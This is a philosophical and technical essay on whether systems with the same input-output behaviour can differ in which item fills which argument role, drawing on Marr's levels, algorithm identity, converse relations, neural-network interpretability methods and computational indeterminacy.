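# Whether systems that behave alike can differ in their internal predicate-argument structure

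## What do "same behaviour" and "predicate-argument structure" mean?

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words but describe different events because they differ in predicate-argument structure. This structure is the division of a content into a predicate (chasing) and the arguments that fill its open places (the chaser and the one chased). Linguists use the notion to describe sentences, logicians use it to describe propositions, and programmers rely on something very close to it when they write a function that takes two inputs in a fixed order. Two systems that process information, such as brains, computers or trained neural networks, might give the same answer to every question and still differ internally in which item they treat as the first argument of an operation. Philosophers of mind have argued over whether such a difference would be real, and neural network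 researchers have developed experiments that bear on the question.

### Who fills which place

"Chase" leaves two positions open, and each of them is an argument place. A role is such a position under a description, here chaser and quarry. A filler is the item that occupies it, here cats or dogs. If letters replace the fillers, as in "x chases y", the letters are variables, which can take different values on different occasions. Binding is whatever in a system's state records that this filler goes with this role, or this value with this variable. (Grammarians sometimes use "predicate" for everything in a sentence except its subject, so that "chase dogs" would be the predicate. Logic and computing use the narrower sense, in which "chase" alone is the predicate and both nouns are arguments.)

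Binding is easy to overlook because word order usually indicates who does what in written English. But word order doesn't always match argument structure. "Dogs chase cats" and "it is dogs that cats chase" both mention dogs first, but in the second the cats are the chasers. A system that stored only the unordered set of cats, dogs and chasing couldn't tell who chases whom. To answer that correctly for both sentences, it needs some form of binding, so in this case behaviour does constrain internal structure. Similarly, 7 − 3 and 3 − 7 have different values, so a device that gets both right has to keep track of which number is which.

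Addition doesn't require a device to distinguish its two numbers. Because 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 both equal 7, an adding machine could swap them every time, or treat them as an unordered pair, and its totals would be the same. The puzzle is about cases like this, where the roles, if there are any, can't be identified from the answer.

### Tables and procedures

A mathematical function is, in effect, a table that pairs each input with one value. It doesn't specify how to compute that value. A procedure is a series of steps for computing it, and many procedures can compute the same function.

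Sorting, for example, is a function that pairs a list with the same items in ascending order, so 4, 1, 3, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. Insertion sort and merge sort produce identical results through different steps. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted, giving first 4, then 1, 4, then 1, 3, 4, then the full list. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half (giving 1, 4 and 2, 3), and combines the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. If insertion sort checks each new item against the sorted ones from the largest down, it compares all six possible pairs of numbers. Merge sort makes five comparisons and never compares 1 with 3.

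The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in his note *Computation versus program*, starts from this point: two computations with the same output are equivalent in that sense, and nobody may assume in advance that they are equivalent in any other. One of his pairs of programs works roughly like this. A machine stamps a pile of letters in red or blue, depending on a switch. One program checks the switch before every letter, while the other checks it once and then stamps the whole pile. Dijkstra stipulates that the switch stays put, and on that condition the piles come out the same. He could prove as much and still not regard the computations as equivalent "in any other useful sense". (Flip the switch halfway through the pile and the outputs differ, which is the sort of fact that experimenters exploit.)

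Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that there is no precise rule for when two programs count as the same procedure. People usually think of an algorithm as a procedure considered apart from the particular program that expresses it. One of the paper's test cases is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual modern version divides and keeps the remainder. Given 21 and 6, it gets a remainder of 3, finds that 3 divides 6, and stops. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, which takes four subtractions for the same pair. It is slower, and a child who has not learned division can carry it out, yet most mathematicians would call either version the Euclidean algorithm. On a very simple machine that stores numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide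 is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference between the two versions disappears.

Blass and his co-authors conclude that whether two algorithms are the same depends on what someone wants them for. Two programs that differ in their use of memory may count as different on a phone and as the same on a large computer. One algorithm can also change gradually into another. Blass sorts exam papers by dealing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion and then merging the stacks. For a class of five, this is pure insertion sort, and for a class of two hundred, it is mostly merging.

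Insertion sort and merge sort are still different procedures, even though the boundary between "same procedure" and "different procedure" is not sharp. But the claim that two systems use different procedures is incomplete unless it specifies the level of detail.

### How much has to match

"Same behaviour" is also vague, and its vagueness does more harm, because much of the disagreement about what behaviour can reveal comes from people having different comparisons in mind.

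The weakest comparison, which we can call sampled agreement, covers only the inputs that someone has tried. It is easy to achieve. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) describes a device that stores a system's outputs for one particular stream of inputs and plays them back. On that stream, the device's outputs are indistinguishable from the system's, but if the device receives a different input, it continues playing the same recording.

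Input-output equivalence is stricter, because it requires the same output for every input in a stated range, tried or untried. The same paper gives the example of an "unfolded" copy, which runs through a chain of separate parts where the original loops back through the same ones. The copy matches the original on every input stream up to a chosen length. Hardly anyone observes input-output equivalence. There are more than 10<sup>38</sup> pairs of 64-bit numbers, so even for an adding machine the claim must rest on a proof or on knowledge of the design. For a trained network there is often neither, and "they behave the same" then means that the two systems agreed on the sampled inputs and someone extrapolated to the rest.

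The strictest comparison, agreement under strain, also includes how long a system takes, which mistakes it makes and how it breaks. Given a thousand items in reverse order, insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort fewer than 9,000. If the items are already in order, insertion sort needs only 999 and merge sort around 5,000. Someone could therefore tell them apart by timing them, without seeing inside. Damage can be just as informative. Deleting one entry from a machine that looks up sums in a table makes it fail on that one sum, whereas breaking the carrying step in a machine that adds digit by digit makes it fail on every sum with a carry.

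Psychologists have long used evidence of this kind. David Marr noted in *Vision* (1982) that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed an algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, but experiments on perception persuaded them that the brain does not use it. Cognitive scientists call the goal of such work strong equivalence. *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, an archived email exchange, explains that the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used "weak equivalence" to mean a match in inputs and outputs, and "strong equivalence" to mean a match at the level of the program. In *What Is Cognitive Psychology*, Dawson (2022) lists relative complexity, errors and intermediate states as the kinds of evidence for strong equivalence.

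*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* presents an argument that if one algorithm gets from the inputs to the outputs, then indefinitely many do, and since they all produce the same outputs, no behavioural evidence could favour one over another. The argument is correct about input-output equivalence, almost by definition. It doesn't contradict Marr, because his evidence came from errors and limits, which "behaviour" doesn't include in this argument.

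Two systems can also match in timing and in their response to damage yet differ internally. A designer can add idle steps to a fast program until its timings match those of a slow one. The result of a damage test depends on where the damage occurs. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on motor control, discusses two neural pathways that produce comparable rhythms with different neurons and mechanisms. One perturbation affects the pathways differently, while another affects them similarly because it does not target the mechanisms in which they differ. The paper adds that two systems have the "same function" only relative to an output that the observer chooses.

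The response to damage also counts as "behaviour" only loosely, because someone usually has to intervene inside the system to damage it. Timing is less helpful with language models than with people, because a standard model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each piece of text it produces, whether the problem is hard or easy.

### Marr's three levels

Marr is better known for separating questions about an information-processing system into three levels, which he explained with a supermarket cash register. The top level covers what the device computes and why. The register adds because addition fits our sense of how prices combine. Buying nothing costs nothing, and the order in which goods reach the cashier doesn't change the total. The middle level covers how the device does this, for instance by adding Arabic numerals from the rightmost digit and carrying where necessary. The bottom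 level covers the physical medium. The register uses wires and transistors, but a child could follow the same steps with a pencil.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) use sorting to illustrate Marr's levels in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. The goal is to sort a list of names, the algorithm might be merge sort or quicksort, and the medium could be a laptop or a person with index cards. They treat each level as a coarser grouping of the level beneath it. An algorithm groups all the physical set-ups that carry out the same steps, and a computation in Marr's sense groups all the algorithms that produce the same input-output table. On this reading, input-output equivalent systems are the same at the top level but may differ at the levels below.

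Marr's middle level includes representation as well as the algorithm, though retellings often mention only the algorithm. He used "representation" to mean a system for making certain information explicit. For example, thirty-seven can be written as 37, 100101 or XXXVII. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten and hard to see whether it is a power of two, and binary reverses this. Argument structure probably belongs at the middle level, if it belongs anywhere in the scheme. For an adding machine, the only fact about order at the top level is that swapping the numbers leaves the sum unchanged, and the bottom level consists of voltages. Whether the machine has a first number and a second number seems to depend on how it represents the numbers it adds.

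The scheme fits neural networks imperfectly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the distinction between algorithm and implementation is less clear in these networks, and that other researchers have divided the levels differently. Still, ignoring levels can cause confusion. Researchers have disagreed about whether different networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 makes 2) learn the same solution, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that do not distinguish levels of abstraction.

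### Looking inside a network

A trained neural network computes in layers, each of which uses arithmetic to turn one list of numbers into another, rather than in lines of code that name its steps. The list that a given input produces at a given point is called an activation vector. Most language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Components of the network read from the stream and add their outputs back to it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that this shared sum in effect connects even components in layers far apart. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions. In "cats chase dogs", a head might add information about "chase" to the vector at "dogs". The other main components, called MLPs, work on each position separately.

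*CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as the part of this web of components that is causally responsible for a specific behaviour. One way to test a proposed circuit is ablation, in which researchers replace a component's output with zero, its average, or a value from some other input, and see how the answer changes. Ablating everything outside the circuit should preserve the behaviour. Seth and colleagues warn that the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. An interchange intervention is similar, but the replacement is the state that the same part of the network has on a particular second input.

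A linear probe reads a network's activations without changing the network. Suppose a researcher collects the activation vectors **h** at the word "cats" from many sentences and labels each by whether the cats are chasing or being chased. The probe is a set of weights **w** and a constant *b*, fitted so that **w**·**h** + *b* is positive when the cats chase and negative when they are chased. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the information is what *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) calls linearly accessible in the vector. It does not show that the network uses the information, or that the information is about chasing. If every chaser in the sample comes first in its sentence, a probe for word position would score just as well. Ablation can show that a component matters without showing what the component represents.

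### Two questions to keep apart

Hardly anyone disputes that systems with the same input-output behaviour can differ in mechanism, meaning the parts and steps that produce the output. The two sorting procedures are one example. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct another, a pair of small networks that have identical input-output laws but can be distinguished by recording from a single internal unit.

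Can such systems also differ in argument structure, that is, in which item they treat as filling which place? A machine that multiplies by repeated addition might treat 3 × 4 as three fours or as four threes, and it is much less clear what would make one of these descriptions right. Systems can also differ in mechanism without differing in argument structure. Insertion sort and merge sort use different procedures, but both can rely on the same comparison, "is this smaller than that?", with the same two places in the same order. So when researchers find that two equally accurate networks work differently inside, it remains open whether the networks differ in their roles and fillers.

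## Can two operations with the same values take their arguments in a different order?

A short argument goes from cases like the multiplying machine, with its three fours or four threes, to a general conclusion about content, meaning what an internal state or operation represents:

1. The content of an operation includes which item fills which of its argument places.
2. For some operations, exchanging the items between the places leaves every value unchanged.
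3. So two systems can return the same value for every input while different items fill the places.
4. So the two systems differ in content, and values do not fix content.

Step 2 holds for any commutative operation, such as addition, whose value stays the same when its arguments change places.

Exchanging the arguments of an operation that isn't commutative, such as subtraction, can change the result. Replacing the operation with its converse, which has the two argument places exchanged, cancels that change. The converse of subtraction is reversed subtraction, which takes its first argument away from its second. Given 4 and then 9, it returns 5, just as subtraction does given 9 and then 4. In general, if *f*\* is the converse of a two-place operation *f*, then *f*\*(y, x) = *f*(x, y) for every x and y by definition. So if this form of the argument works, it works for every two-place operation.

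The weak point is the move from step 2 to step 3. According to step 2, an exchange would not change the values. This could be because the exchange is real but doesn't show in the values, or because there is nothing to exchange.

### Five threes or three fives

Two procedures, P and Q, multiply positive whole numbers by repeated addition, starting from a total of zero. Given m and n, in that order, P adds m to the total n times, and Q adds n to the total m times. Given 3 and 5, P adds 3 five times and Q adds 5 three times.

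| Passes completed | P, given 3 then 5 | Q, given 3 then 5 | P, given 5 then 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 15 (finished) | 15 (finished) |
| 4 | 12 | | |
| 5 | 15 (finished) | | |

The last two columns match because Q is P with its inputs swapped, so Q(x, y) = P(y, x). They match in every intermediate total as well as in the result. P(x, y) and Q(x, y) always give the same product because y copies of x and x copies of y add up to the same number.

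So the two are input-output equivalent, but if someone stops them after two passes, P holds 6 and Q holds 10. (With 4 and 4 as inputs, the totals would be the same at every pass, so equal numbers are no use for telling them apart.)

The intermediate totals also have different natural readings. Suppose the first input is the number of bottles in a crate and the second is the number of crates. P adds one full crate at a time, so its 6 is the number of bottles in two crates. Each of Q's passes corresponds to taking one bottle from every crate, so its 10 is the number of bottles taken from five crates after two passes. Someone who read Q's 10 as the contents of full crates would get three and a third crates.

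### Is the order only in the notation?

The main objection to the argument is that the order of the arguments belongs to the way we write operations down. Speech and writing put words in a line, so we have to put one of the two numbers before the other. It doesn't follow that anything in the machine comes first.

Philosophers have worked out this objection in detail for relations, asking whether a's being above b is a different fact from b's being below a. *Relations* (2016), by Fraser MacBride in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the problem. A relation is symmetric if it always holds both ways, as "next to" does, and non-symmetric otherwise. Loving is non-symmetric because Antony can love Cleopatra without her loving him. On an account now called directionalism, which goes back to Bertrand Russell, a non-symmetric relation runs from one thing to another. It then seems arbitrary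 to accept a relation that runs one way but not its converse, which runs the other way. So every non-symmetric relation should have a distinct converse.

But this conflicts with two other plausible claims. One is that the cat's being on top of the mat and the mat's being underneath the cat are the same state of affairs. The other is that no state of affairs can arise from two different relations, because states have relations as constituents, much as molecules have atoms. Together, these claims imply that "on top of" and "underneath" stand for the same relation and not for distinct converses, so at least one of the three claims is false. Kit Fine presented this problem in *Neutral Relations* (2000) and proposed an account in which relations have no direction.

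Williamson (1985), in *Converse relations*, raised the separate problem of what could make a word stand for a relation rather than its converse. Suppose that "above" stood for the relation *below*, and that English speakers also read the names on either side of it in the opposite order. "The cat is above the mat" would then mean that the mat is below the cat, which is true in the same circumstances. The same holds for every other sentence containing the word, so nothing in how people use "above" could show which relation they meant. If the relations are distinct, it is indeterminate which one each word stands for, and that is a reason to deny that they are distinct.

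I think this is a severe problem for the crossed form of the argument. Suppose one researcher describes a component as subtracting y from x, and another describes it as applying reversed subtraction to y and x. They agree about every output, voltage and intermediate state, because only the description has changed. Opening up the machine wouldn't help them, and it is hard to see what they disagree about.

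Philosophers haven't settled whether converses are distinct. Orilia (2022) lists Peter van Inwagen among those who accept converse relations and Williamson, Fine and MacBride among those who reject them. He considers both exclusive positions unsatisfactory because he finds the demands behind each side's arguments reasonable. Dixon, in *How to Be a Postmodal Directionalist*, defends directionalism against Fine's argument. Dorr, in *Non-symmetric Relations*, argues that there are necessarily no non-symmetric relations.

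Even if directionalism were true, it would give little support to the commutative form of the argument. As Dixon states the view, each symmetric relation is identical to its converse. The corresponding claim about operations would be that a commutative operation is its own converse, so multiplication with the places exchanged is still multiplication. If P and Q differ in argument structure, the difference therefore has to come from how they multiply.

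### Which number does the counting?

P and Q survive the objection because their runs are two different states of affairs, not one state described first with a relation and then with its converse. Suppose x bears a relation to y when x is added to the total y times. In P's run, 3 bears this relation to 5, and in Q's run, 5 bears it to 3. These states differ just as Antony's loving Cleopatra differs from Cleopatra's loving Antony. We use the converse only if we redescribe P's run by saying that 5 is the number of times 3 is added, which is the same state in different words, just as "the mat is underneath the cat" redescribes the cat's being on the mat.

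Critics of directionalism also distinguish these two cases. They deny that relations have a direction, but they agree that Antony's loving Cleopatra differs from her loving him. They disagree about how to explain the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fine explains it by appealing to other states. Antony's loving Cleopatra is the state we get from Abelard's loving Eloise by substituting Antony for Abelard and Cleopatra for Eloise. MacBride objects that substitution is also order-sensitive, since substituting a for b is different from substituting b for a. He adds that the two states would seem to differ even if nobody else loved anybody. He thinks the difference is real and has no deeper explanation.

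There is a good reply to the objection, at least for P and Q. Even if the order of arguments is only notation, the two procedures assign their inputs differently to the same two roles. One number is the counter, which determines when the machine stops, and the other is the number added. Neither role comes first, so the difference between P and Q doesn't depend on order.

This reply resembles positionalism, the view that a relation has argument positions with no order among them. On this view, Antony's loving Cleopatra differs from Cleopatra's loving Antony in who occupies which position. A standard complaint is that positionalism explains relations using positions and the assignment of things to them, which we understand no better than relations. The complaint is less worrying for P because we can say what makes a number the counter without mentioning positions. Changing that number changes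 how many passes the machine makes. Replacing 5 with 6 in P's run adds one pass, while replacing 3 with 7 keeps the number of passes at five but makes each pass add 7 to the total.

However, we can say that P and Q assign their inputs differently only if we know which input of P corresponds to which input of Q. Suppose P is a box with a socket at each end. The left socket takes the number to add, and the right one takes the counter. If we turn the box around, the left socket takes the counter, so the box now fits the description of Q. If two such boxes are lying unplugged on a bench, there is no fact about whether they are both P or one of each. There is a fact once something outside the boxes determines which sockets correspond, for example if the same gauge feeds bottles per crate into the left socket of both. "First" and "second" are then just names for the two sources, and swapping the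 names wouldn't change which source supplies the counter.

Identifying arguments by their roles also changes the conclusion about the crossed subtraction. Suppose an engineer crosses the wires to a subtracting machine and then swaps its subtraction unit for a reversed one. The two changes cancel, so the machine still subtracts the right socket's number from the left socket's number. The extra crossing is a difference in mechanism, but each number has the same role as before. So the form of the argument that seemed to apply to every operation supports its conclusion only if order matters apart from role, and the objection gives us good reason to doubt that.

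Two machines that subtract can give the same number different roles, but swapping the order of the arguments isn't enough to produce this difference. To find 9 − 4, one machine might start at 9 and count down four steps to 5. Another might start at 4, count up to 9, and report that this took five steps. The first machine uses 9 as the starting point and 4 as the number of steps, while the second uses 4 as the starting point and 9 as the target. Both give the same answer whenever they subtract a smaller number from a larger one.

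### An adder with no first number

The appeal to roles fails when a machine treats its two inputs exactly alike. Suppose an adder receives 3 and 5 as two handfuls of pebbles, tips both at once into a single pan and counts the total. Swapping the handfuls changes nothing at any stage. Stopping the machine early or looking inside it doesn't help, because nothing about the machine makes 3 the first number or the second.

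An ordinary binary adding circuit is similar. At each digit, one part of the circuit checks whether exactly one of the two incoming digits is 1, and another checks whether both are. Exchanging the digits affects neither check. (This takes for granted which voltage stands for 1, and relabelled logic gates raise a separate problem about that.)

The difficulty doesn't come from addition itself, because a machine can add in a way that gives the two numbers different roles. For example, it can start at the first number and count up one at a time, using the second number as the number of steps. Given 3 and 5, it passes through 4, 5, 6 and 7 before it reaches 8. A machine with the roles swapped starts at 5 and passes through 6 and 7. These two machines differ in the way that P and Q do. So knowing that an operation is commutative doesn't tell us whether a machine that carries it out has distinct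 roles for its arguments.

Swapping the inputs and watching for a change doesn't always help either. A third machine might compare the numbers and always start from the larger, which saves steps. Given 3 and 5 in either order, it starts at 5 and counts up three. Swapping the inputs doesn't change the counting, even though the machine has a starting point and a step counter, because neither role is tied to a particular socket. To find the roles, a researcher would have to change the size of the numbers and see what each one controls.

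Positionalists also face the problem of the pan. Dixon (2022) gives the example of Goethe and Charlotte Buff. His loving her is a different state of affairs from her loving him, but his being next to her is the same state as her being next to him. If "next to" had two positions, Goethe and Buff could fill them in two ways, so there would be two ways for them to be next to each other, which is absurd. One solution is to give "next to" a single position with room for two occupants.

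That seems right for the pan as well. It has one role, "number to include in the sum", and both inputs fill it. The role has to allow repeats, because 3 + 3 is 6 and a machine that kept only a list of the distinct numbers in the pan would have a single 3, but it doesn't need a first place and a second place. For this machine the argument from identical values stops at step 3, because we can swap the numerals when we write down the sum, but nothing in the machine corresponds to that swap.

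Small physical differences between a machine's inputs, such as one wire being a little longer or one handful landing a moment earlier, play no part in how the machine gets from two numbers to their sum. If any physical asymmetry were enough for a difference in role, every device would have a first argument, and we would learn nothing about how a system adds from being told that it treats one item as its first argument. It is more reasonable to ask whether the asymmetry matters at the level of detail at which the machine works with numbers. In P it does, because one input fixes the size of the steps and the other fixes how many there are.

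A less clear case is a multiplication table built as a grid of lamps, where one input selects a row, the other selects a column, and the lamp where they cross shows the product. Rows and columns are distinct parts of the device, but it is harder to say whether they are distinct roles, since each does for its input exactly what the other does, and turning the grid on its side would exchange them. The case for two roles would be stronger if the device first found the row and then searched along it for the column.

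### Are P and Q the same algorithm?

Computer science has no agreed rule for when two algorithms are the same that we could apply to P and Q. The logician Richard Shore asked for one in a list of problems he called "probably pie-in-the-sky". Blass and colleagues wrote their paper to support that assessment, and several of their reasons are relevant to operations whose arguments are swapped.

Behavioural equivalence is a strict standard that requires two programs to have the same possible states, the same initial states and the same rule for moving from each state to the next. P and Q fail it at the first pass, but so do some programs that most people would count as one algorithm. For example, a variant of Euclid's algorithm replaces the ordinary remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple. For 21 and 13, the usual version produces the remainders 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the variant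 produces 5, 2, 1 and 0. The two versions share no intermediate state on some inputs, but people still call both the Euclidean algorithm.

Renaming the variables in a program can also break behavioural equivalence. Blass and his co-authors think that a reasonable renaming shouldn't change the algorithm. P and Q are a hard case for this view, because if P is written as a program with inputs x and y, exchanging the two letters throughout produces Q. If the letters are arbitrary, P and Q are one algorithm. If x also labels a socket connected to a particular gauge, exchanging the letters changes which gauge supplies the counter. Even harmless-looking renamings can matter in practice. Blass and his co-authors give the example of identifiers as long as *War and Peace*, which a compiler would have to read and compare, and which might make it crash.

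A similar ambiguity arises when one program sorts numbers into increasing order and another sorts them into decreasing order. Blass and his co-authors observe that we can regard these as one algorithm with two ways of formatting the output, or as one algorithm applied to two different orderings. "Smaller than" and "greater than" are converses, so the choice is partly whether to put the reversal in the relation or in the output format.

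Their point that sameness depends on purpose applies to P and Q with little change. To multiply 3 by 1,000,000, P makes a million passes and Q makes three, so anyone who cares about running time will count them as different. A mathematician proving that repeated addition gives the right product will probably write one proof and note that the other is the same with the letters swapped.

P and Q also illustrate their worry about gradual change. Consider a mixed procedure for x times y that adds x to the total *k* times and then adds y − *k* to it x times. For 3 and 5 with *k* = 1, it adds 3 once and then adds 4 three times, passing through 3, 7, 11 and 15. With *k* = 5 the procedure is P, and with *k* = 0 it is Q. For large numbers there are thousands of procedures in between, and changing *k* by one seems like a minor change. If each procedure is the same algorithm as its neighbour, and sameness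 is transitive, then P and Q are the same algorithm. Anyone who denies this has to say which step changes the algorithm or deny that sameness is transitive. In the middle of the series, there is also no single answer to which number is the counter, because 3 is the number added for part of the run and the counter for the rest.

I don't think the argument from identical values depends on solving this problem. Suppose we count P and Q as the same algorithm because a renaming turns either into the other. With the same gauges attached, the left-hand number is still the counter in Q and the number added in P. So two systems can run the same algorithm, in a legitimate sense, and differ in which item fills which role.

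Some researchers have since proposed other standards. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of what happens as a program runs. By this standard, two programs with different code can be the same algorithm, such as two that both return whichever truth value they receive. P and Q are different algorithms if the traces include the running total.

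Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs. We can turn one program into another by applying a series of automatic rewriting rules, each of which must work on every program without changing what it computes. The distance is the complexity of the most complex rule in the series, taking the series for which that complexity is lowest. A rule that swapped the inputs of every program would be short, but it isn't allowed because it would change the results of subtraction. A rule that turns P into Q and leaves all other programs alone is allowed, and it is also short because P and Q are short. So the distance between P and Q is small but greater than zero. Adding a comment to P doesn't affect how it runs, but it also produces a program at a small distance from P, so we couldn't tell from the distance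 alone whether two programs differ in their argument places or only in their comments.

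## Does behaviour settle which function a system computes?

The comparison of P and Q assumed that both machines multiply. But a machine's inputs and outputs are voltages or pebbles, and what these stand for is a separate question. Philosophers of computing illustrate the problem with a simple device that has two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts. The output is 5 volts only when both inputs are.

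Consider a circuit that outputs 5 V exactly when both inputs are 5 V. If 5 V means true, the circuit is an AND gate, whose output is true only when both inputs are true. If 5 V means false, it is an OR gate, whose output is true when at least one input is.

| Inputs | Output | If 5 V means true | If 5 V means false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
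| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, define computational indeterminacy as the situation in which a fixed physical system potentially computes several functions and there is no fact about which one it is actually computing. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in a paper with the same title, trace the example of a gate that could be computing either AND or OR to the engineer Ralph Slutz, who had an essentially similar gate in about 1950. They don't think indeterminacy is a problem that needs solving, and they speculate that brains exploit it by using one structure for several tasks. Because of indeterminacy, though, a scientist who finds that a neural structure fits a function has more work to do before claiming that it computes only that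 function. Saying that the structure computes "AND or OR" would still predict its behaviour, but would be less informative than either answer alone.

### Relabelling is not exchanging

A two-input gate has four possible input combinations, and its output for each can be true or false, so there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 such gates. Relabelling swaps true and false in both the inputs and the output. A gate *f* therefore becomes the gate whose value for x and y is not-*f*(not-x, not-y), which logicians call its dual.

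For a gate to come through unchanged, its output for two trues must be the opposite of its output for two falses, and its outputs for the two mixed combinations must also be opposites. That leaves two free choices, so 2<sup>2</sup> = 4 gates are their own duals. The other 12 change, which is the number that Fresco and Miłkowski (2019), in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, give. (The count assumes one labelling for all the wires. Anyone who relabelled the output alone would change every gate.)

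Exchanging the inputs changes their order but not what 5 V means. It swaps the two mixed combinations, true-false and false-true, and leaves the other two as they were. A gate is unchanged if its outputs for the mixed combinations are equal. That leaves three outputs to choose freely, so 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 gates are unchanged.

| Gates | Number | Changed by relabelling? | Changed by exchange? |
|---|---|---|---|
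| AND, OR, their negations, "exactly one", "both or neither", always true, always false | 8 | yes | no |
| copy the first input, copy the second, negate the first, negate the second | 4 | no | yes |
| "first and not second", "second and not first", "first or not second", "second or not first" | 4 | yes | yes |

No gate survives both changes, because its outputs for the mixed combinations would have to be both opposite and equal.

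The AND/OR case, which dominates the literature, doesn't involve argument order. Relabelling the device changes what its voltages stand for, but its left input is still its left input. Similarly, an adder that turns 3 and 5 into 8 also multiplies if we read each number n as 2<sup>n</sup>, because 8 × 32 = 256. Reading the adder as a multiplier also leaves both inputs in their places.

For the eight gates in the top row, we can't learn the order of the inputs from the table, even after we settle what each voltage means. For the other eight, such as the gate whose output is true only when the first input is true and the second isn't, crossing the wires changes the output, so behaviour does show which input makes which difference.

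### Three voltage ranges

Relabelling assumes that we already know which voltages to treat as one value. In *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), Shagrir describes a device for which this grouping is also unsettled. Two gates receive the same pair of inputs, each between 0 and 10 volts, and both gates distinguish low (under 2.5), medium (2.5 to 5) and high (over 5) voltages. Both give a low output if both inputs are low. The first gate gives a high output if both inputs are high, and the second gives a high output if exactly one input is high. In every other case the output is medium.

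If we count low and medium as 0 and high as 1, the first gate is AND, the second is "exactly one", and together they add two binary digits. Two high inputs, for example, give outputs of high and medium, or 10, which is binary for two. If we instead count low as 0 and medium and high as 1, both gates are OR gates. When both inputs are medium, at 4 volts, both outputs are medium too. On the first grouping the device has added 0 and 0 and got 0, while on the second it has taken two 1s and returned two 1s.

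Here 0 always means the lower voltages, so the ambiguity doesn't come from reversing the labels. A trained network has many continuous values, which can be grouped in far more ways.

Grouping ranges can also hide the fact that the order of a device's inputs matters. Shagrir's device doesn't illustrate this, because swapping its inputs never changes the output. But another gate might output medium when its left input is medium and its right input is low, and output low when those inputs are swapped. A table that separates all three ranges shows this difference, while one that groups low with medium does not.

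### Does content decide?

One response is that what a system's states represent determines which function it computes. Mark Sprevak draws this conclusion from the AND/OR device, as Dewhurst reports in *Individuation without representation* (2016). No physical fact about the gate makes 5 V mean true, so we need at least that much representational content to say whether it is an AND gate or an OR gate.

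Shagrir starts from the fact that a physical system can implement several formal structures at once, as the device with three ranges does. When scientists describe a system computationally, however, they mention only the structure that underlies the task they are studying. Something has to select that structure, and Shagrir argues that an aspect of the content of the system's states does so.

Shagrir's main example is a component of the human visual system that works out depth from the difference between the two eyes' images. He imagines creatures elsewhere with a physically identical component in their hearing, which works out properties of sounds. If one structure underlies the visual task and another the auditory task, theories of vision and of hearing would describe the two components differently, even though each component implements both structures. The example is persuasive only if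 identical parts could serve the two tasks through different structures, which Shagrir assumes at this stage.

Shagrir doesn't discuss pairs like P and Q, but his view suggests how to treat them. Their running totals differ, so the two machines implement different structures whatever their states represent. Content is needed to decide whether that difference is computational. If the task is only to report how many bottles there are, the multiplication table may be all the structure that matters, and P and Q are then computationally the same. If someone also relies on the running total as the number of bottles in the crates loaded so far, the steps are part of the task, and the machines are computationally different.

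The adder with a single pan is a harder test. Suppose a shopkeeper tips in yesterday's stock from one hand and today's delivery from the other. The handfuls represent different things, so a defender of the semantic view might say that the sum has one argument place for stock and another for deliveries, even though nothing in the pan distinguishes them. It seems more accurate to say that the sum has two fillers with different histories. The shopkeeper needs to know which handful is which, but the addition doesn't depend on it.

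### Does the mechanism decide?

Piccinini (2008), in *Computation without Representation*, argues that the functional properties of a system's states fix what it computes, and that a mechanistic explanation can specify these properties without mentioning meaning. Dewhurst applies this approach to the AND/OR device. He concedes that nothing in the device makes it AND rather than OR, but it still differs from its mirror image, whose output is 0 V only when both inputs are 0 V. When one input is 0 V and the other is 5 V, the original returns 0 V and the mirror image returns 5 V. We can tell them apart without deciding what either voltage means, and Dewhurst thinks this is all that computational identity requires. He treats whether a device is AND or OR as a later question about how a larger system uses it.

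Dewhurst treats Shagrir's device in the same way. On his view, it processes three kinds of digit, and the two groupings are interpretations that we add. It follows that an adder with three voltage ranges and an adder with two are not computationally equivalent, even though both add. Dewhurst accepts this, and admits that the same reasoning might imply that no two physical systems are ever equivalent, since no two are physically exactly alike. Shagrir's *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2020) raises this threat to equivalence as part of its reply to the mechanists.

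Fresco and Miłkowski think that a mechanist need not treat every physical difference between gates as a difference in computation. They identify a computation by the number of distinct digits, the number of processing units, and the input-output relations between the digits within the surrounding system. On this account, a gate whose low range starts at 0.11 V performs the same computation as one whose low range starts at 0.1 V, and a gate that runs on water pressure can be equivalent to an electrical one.

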